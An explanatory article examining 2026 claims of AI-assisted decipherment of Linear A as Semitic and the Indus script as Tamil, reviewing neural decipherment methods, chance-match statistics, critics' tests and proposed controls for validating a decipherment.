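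That conclusion is open to doubt, because sequences that don't record speech can also be partly predictable. British car registration plates, for instance, put letters and digits in fixed places. *Indus Signs as Merchant Marks* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, argues that the signs could be marks for administering trade, since they occur on portable objects found with weights and seals. Bahata Ansumali Mukhopadhyay, a computer scientist who once worked with a member of the Mumbai group, has concluded in several journal articles that the signs do not spell out words in any language. If so, the signs could still have meanings, but looking for Tamil or Sanskrit words would not reveal them.

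Nisha Yadav, one of the Mumbai researchers, told The Indian Express, "We can write in the Indus script, but we cannot read it." A language model trained on the seals would also be able to write in the script without being able to read it.

### Programs built for decipherment

Researchers had built programs specifically for decipherment before anyone tried Claude. They tested these programs on scripts that people can already read, so they could check the answers. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, tested theirs on Linear B and Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language closely related to Hebrew.

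Their program looks for cognates, which are words in different languages that come from the same older word, such as English "water" and German "Wasser". It receives a list of words in the lost language and a list in the known one, but no information about which words belong together. For Linear B, it works roughly as follows:

1. Give every possible pair of a Linear B word and a Greek word the same small weight.
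2. Train a network on the weighted pairs to turn Linear B signs into Greek letters.
3. Have the network generate Greek spellings for each Linear B word, and measure how far these are from each word in the Greek list.
4. Choose a set of pairs with the smallest total distance, using each word no more than once.
5. Give the chosen pairs more weight, reset the network and return to step 2.

The distance in step 3 is an average over the spellings s that the network might generate for a Linear B word x:

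distance(x, y) = sum over s of P(s | x) × edit distance(s, y)

The edit distance between two spellings is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The distance between "Knosos" and "Knossos" is 1.

Step 4 can correct a match that looks right on its own. Suppose two Linear B words have these invented distances from two Greek place names:

| | Amnisos | Knossos |
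|---|---|---|
| First word | 1 | 2 |
| Second word | 2 | 6 |

Each word is closest to "Amnisos", but only one of them can be matched with it. Matching the first word with "Amnisos" gives a total distance of 1 + 6 = 7, while matching the second with it gives 2 + 2 = 4. The program therefore matches the first word with "Knossos".

Here is how often the program found the right cognate:

| Test | Accuracy |
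|---|---|
| Ugaritic and Hebrew, cognates only | 93.5% |
| Ugaritic and Hebrew, with unrelated words included | 65.9% |
| Linear B and Greek, cognates only | 84.7% |
| Linear B and Greek names, with unmatched Linear B words included | 67.3% |

A 2010 program had reached 60.4% on the harder Ugaritic test, although its developers had also given it information about how Hebrew words divide into stems and endings.

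#### What the program was given in advance

The last test in the table imitates how Michael Ventris used place names. The program had 919 Linear B words and 455 Greek names of places, gods and people, so about half the Linear B words had no match. It was not given the sounds of the Linear B signs and treated them as arbitrary symbols.

Even so, Luo and colleagues gave the program a great deal of help. They specified that the related language was Greek and marked where each word began and ended. They also took both lists from a modern dictionary of Linear B, which exists only because scholars have deciphered the script. Every Greek name therefore had a Linear B counterpart, whereas Ventris had to guess which names might appear on the tablets.

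An accuracy of 67.3% on this test means about 306 correct names. The program matched words in a list and did not translate any sentences. An account quoted in Language Log's *Toward the decipherment of Harappan* reports the result as 67.3% of Linear B's words, which makes the program sound close to reading the tablets.

The program also relied on what the researchers knew about how languages change. For example, sounds in cognates usually stay in the same order, so the program penalized matches that skipped or rearranged signs. Accuracy on the harder Ugaritic test fell from 65.9% to 0% without this penalty, and to 8.6% without the procedure for choosing pairs. A few thousand words were enough only because general knowledge about languages had already ruled out most possible answers.

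#### An unknown relative and missing word divisions

Most undeciphered scripts lack both a known relative and clear divisions between words. *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a second program that needs neither. It searches each inscription for stretches that could correspond to words in a known language and leaves the remaining signs unexplained.

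Suppose the script has 30 signs. The program gives each unexplained sign a probability of 1/30, so four in a row have a probability of 1/810,000. If the same four signs match a known word, and each sign has a probability of 1/2 given the sound it should represent, their combined probability is 1/16, so the program will select the match.

The program also uses information about how people produce sounds. For instance, people make both "b" and "p" by closing the lips and then releasing the air, and the two sounds differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate. A "b" is therefore more likely to change into a "p" over the centuries than a "k" is to change into an "m". Another rule makes the program less likely to drop sounds altogether.

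The researchers penalize the program if it matches less than a set share of the text. This pushes it to find matches in any language, so matches alone are not evidence of a relationship. The researchers had to compare how closely different languages fit, and their measure correctly identified the relatives of Gothic and Ugaritic.

The researchers then tried Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain. The program did not find strong evidence that Iberian is related to Basque, which agrees with the view most specialists now hold. In a test on personal names, where scholars know some of the answers, the correct answer was among the program's ten best suggestions 75% of the time. The program did not translate Iberian, but its ability to return a negative result makes it more trustworthy than a method that always finds a relationship.

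Neither program is ready for the two scripts in the 2026 claims. The first can handle syllables but needs a known related language, and nobody has established one for Linear A. The second handles only alphabets.

### Di Mino's Semitic reading of Linear A

Di Mino began working on Linear A in January 2026 and dates his main idea to 22 May. He was studying a prayer formula that recurs at five sanctuary sites on Crete. Scholars could already sound out most of it from Linear B, but the first word contained the unread sign \*301. In the Iouktas inscription, this word is A-TA-I-\*301-WA-JA.

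Semitic languages build most of their words on roots of three consonants. In Arabic, for example, k-t-b gives *kitāb* ("book") and *kātib* ("writer"). Di Mino proposes that \*301 stands for "na", so the word ends in *na-wa-ja*. He connects this with the root N-W-Y, "to dwell", and reads the text as a prayer to a goddess in a forerunner of biblical Hebrew.

Di Mino came up with the idea and used Claude Code, a version of Claude for coding, to build the programs that tested it. The claim therefore doesn't depend on Claude having learned Minoan, and a mistake in the claim would not show that Claude had failed at translation.

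One difficulty with this reading is that it gives the script two signs for the syllable "na". The inscription already contains one, which appears twice in the word U-NA-KA-NA-SI alone. This is possible, because scripts sometimes keep two signs for similar sounds, but it needs an explanation.

Di Mino also proposes readings for 39 other signs, English translations for 408 words, and sound values for five Linear B signs that had no agreed value. The Linear B signs may offer the best test of his work, because specialists can read the Greek around them. If his values turn several unreadable words into Greek words or names that suit their contexts, that would be evidence for his work from a language he did not choose.

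AI Clambake reported in mid-June that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claims, but did not include any of the reviewers' findings. Its writer mentions knowing Di Mino socially.

### How easily a root matches by chance

Finding a Semitic root in a Minoan word is weaker evidence than it may seem, because such matches can arise by chance. The 22 consonants of the Hebrew alphabet, for example, allow 22³ = 10,648 patterns of three. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of these were real roots, a random pattern would match one about 19% of the time.

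Readers of Linear A usually have to allow more than one reading of each sign. Linear B, for example, uses the same signs for "l" and "r", and its signs for "k" also serve for "g". If each of three consonants has two possible readings, there are 2³ = 8 patterns to try. Treating them as independent, the chance that at least one is a real root is:

1 − (1 − 0.188)⁸ ≈ 0.81

The last column of the table gives the chance of finding a root for every word in a text of five random words:

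| Readings allowed per consonant | Patterns to try | Chance of a match for one word | Chance of a match for all five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19% | about 1 in 4,300 |
| 2 | 8 | 81% | 35% |
| 3 | 27 | 99.6% | 98% |

With three possible readings for each consonant, nearly any short text will appear to be Semitic. The roots also have to make sense together, but this is a weak test because a root can have several related meanings and an unknown prayer could be about almost anything.

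A sign with no accepted value allows even more readings. If the other two consonants are fixed and the third can be any of the 22, there is a 99% chance that at least one choice gives a real root. Even if only one root in ten would suit a prayer, the chance of finding a suitable one is still about 34%.

Given these figures, the match with N-W-Y should not count for much by itself, though Di Mino could still be right, since a correct reading would also produce real roots. The five sanctuary sites don't supply five separate matches, because the word is much the same at each of them and a value that works at one will probably work at the others. The regional variations would be better evidence if they followed known rules of Semitic languages.

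### Raj's Tamil reading of the Indus seals

Raj announced his result on X on 24 November, and National Geographic described it on 4 December. He and his collaborator had started by asking Claude to decipher the script. Claude replied that this was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Linear B had been deciphered without one and asked how. The general approach came from Raj's question and the history of Linear B, and Claude did much of the detailed work.

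The method assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals contain names and titles. The paper describes a typical seal as having an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude then judged what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and translated the word for that object into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. Finally, it assessed which language's personal names best fitted the seals.

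Tamil came out ahead. Raj says he can read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. The paper claims to have deciphered 150 signs that make up 86% of the legible ones. That figure presumably counts every occurrence of a sign, since the script has hundreds of different signs. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

Using Claude to judge the languages is a weakness. Much of the literature it learned from argues that the Indus script records a Dravidian language, so it might favour Tamil for that reason. Louie Merriam, a high-school student who works on the script with the computer scientist Rajesh Rao, tries to reduce this problem by giving an AI only the data and asking for patterns and anomalies. This helps, although a model might still recognize the Indus signs.

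#### Japanese names from the same code

Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, asked whether the system favoured "picture-friendly" names. In English, for example, a seal with a fish, a hill and a bird could be read as the surnames Fish, Hill and Bird. A language with more names of this kind would fit the seals better even if it was unrelated to them.

Garlapati ran Raj's code with Japanese and found that it could also "read" the same seal. There is no good reason to think the people of the Indus cities spoke Japanese, so this is strong evidence that a successful reading of a seal means little. It is weaker evidence against the comparison between languages, because Tamil might still fit the whole set of seals better than Japanese does. Raj would need to show that it does, using equally long lists of names for both languages and the same freedom in interpreting the pictures. Garlapati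 concluded that the script has not been deciphered, and other critics also said that the code failed their tests.

As a control, Raj scrambled the signs on the seals and tested each language again, reasoning that a real pattern should disappear. But scrambling destroys the order of opener, middle, count and closer, so any method that relies on this order should do worse on scrambled seals, whatever language it uses. The test can therefore show that the seals have a structure, which the Mumbai group had already found, but not that the language is Tamil.

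#### Many incompatible readings

Bando Research Corporation's *Deciphering Indus Script as Japanese* (2021) proposes Japanese as the script's actual language, not just as a test case. yajnadevam (2024), in *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, treats the inscriptions as a cryptogram in Shannon's sense and reads them as grammatical Sanskrit. *New Research* (2026) interprets the signs as a notation for mixing metals and reports confirming this on 10 of 12 seals. At most one of these readings can be right, though all three papers report confirmation from the seals.

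Shannon's calculation does not by itself rule out the Sanskrit claim, which treats most of the signs as variants of just 76. Assigning 300 signs to 76 groups would add 300 × log₂ 76, or about 1,900 bits, to the key. If the text is as redundant as English, about 600 more signs should be enough to determine these assignments, and about 20,000 survive. But this works only if the solver applies the same key everywhere, without choosing word divisions or supplying missing vowels afresh on each seal. In *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, a member of a mailing list for scholars of India who works with computers and Sanskrit notes that the paper was never peer reviewed and doubts that it would pass.

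The government of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu encouraged such claims in January 2025 by offering $1 million for a decipherment. Rao told The Indian Express that he received some 200 emails with claims in the first two months. If 200 people each tried a wrong idea that had a 1% chance of passing some statistical test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

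AI makes this problem worse in one respect. Raj could compare three languages without being an expert in all of them, and with scripts like Di Mino's, one person can try hundreds of ideas and report the one that works. Readers therefore need to know how many ideas failed.

### What would count as a successful decipherment

A decipherment has to explain evidence that its author did not use to build it, as Ventris's did with the tablet about tripods. Someone who claims to have read the Indus script could publish fixed values for the signs and then apply them to newly excavated seals. If the values are right, the new texts should make sense without further adjustment.

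A researcher could also set aside part of the existing text before starting, for example 800 of the 4,000 inscribed objects. But most Indus inscriptions are "brief and highly repetitive", according to the linguist Steve Bonta, quoted in Live Science, so many of the reserved inscriptions would closely resemble ones the researcher had used. The researcher would have to remove these, just as developers remove training passages from a test set.

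The linguist Brent Davis tested whether the Phaistos Disc records the same language as Linear A. According to Naked Science's *Лингвист восстановил возможное звучание всех знаков Фестского диска*, he gave a trial sound value to each of the disc's 45 signs and found that 108 of its 115 different pairs of neighbouring syllables also occur in Linear A. He offers these values as a test of a hypothesis, not as a decipherment. When he was unsure of a sign, however, he preferred the value that produced more pairs found in Linear A. For example, one sign could be "qi" or "wa", and the Linear A texts have *qi-tu* twice and *wa-tu* once. Part of the agreement therefore comes from his choices. Interpreting the figure of 108 would require knowing how many pairs match when the same procedure is applied to a disc with its signs shuffled.

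For the Indus seals, a better control than scrambling the order of the signs would be to keep the order and shuffle the meanings, so that the fish sign might get the reading of a jar, and the jar that of a man. A program could do this 999 times, repeating the whole search for names each time. If the pictures had nothing to do with the readings, the chance of being able to read more seals with the real meanings than with every shuffled version would be at most 1 in 1,000. The program must be equally free to adjust the readings in every version, or the comparison will favour the original. Repeating the test with Japanese and other unrelated languages would then show whether the result was specific to Tamil.

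Scholars can check some proposed meanings of Linear A words in another way, because they can read the numbers in its accounts. On several tablets, the number after the word *ku-ro* is the sum of the numbers before it, so *ku-ro* must mean something like "total". Gordon connected it with a Semitic word for "all", but the arithmetic supports the meaning whether or not he was right about the language. If Di Mino's dictionary gives meanings for other words in the accounts, scholars may be able to check some of them in a similar way.

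Finally, other people should be able to reach the same translation independently. In 1857, the Royal Asiatic Society in London had four scholars separately translate the same newly published Assyrian inscription and submit their versions sealed. The translations agreed closely enough to persuade many doubters that scholars could read the script. Researchers could repeat this test for Linear A by having several people separately translate unpublished texts using only Di Mino's sign values and grammar.

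Asking Claude for a second translation would not be an equivalent test, because Claude would probably repeat its mistakes. A model from another company is also trained on much the same scholarship. Two models could agree that the fish sign means "star" only because both were trained on texts containing the old Dravidian proposal.
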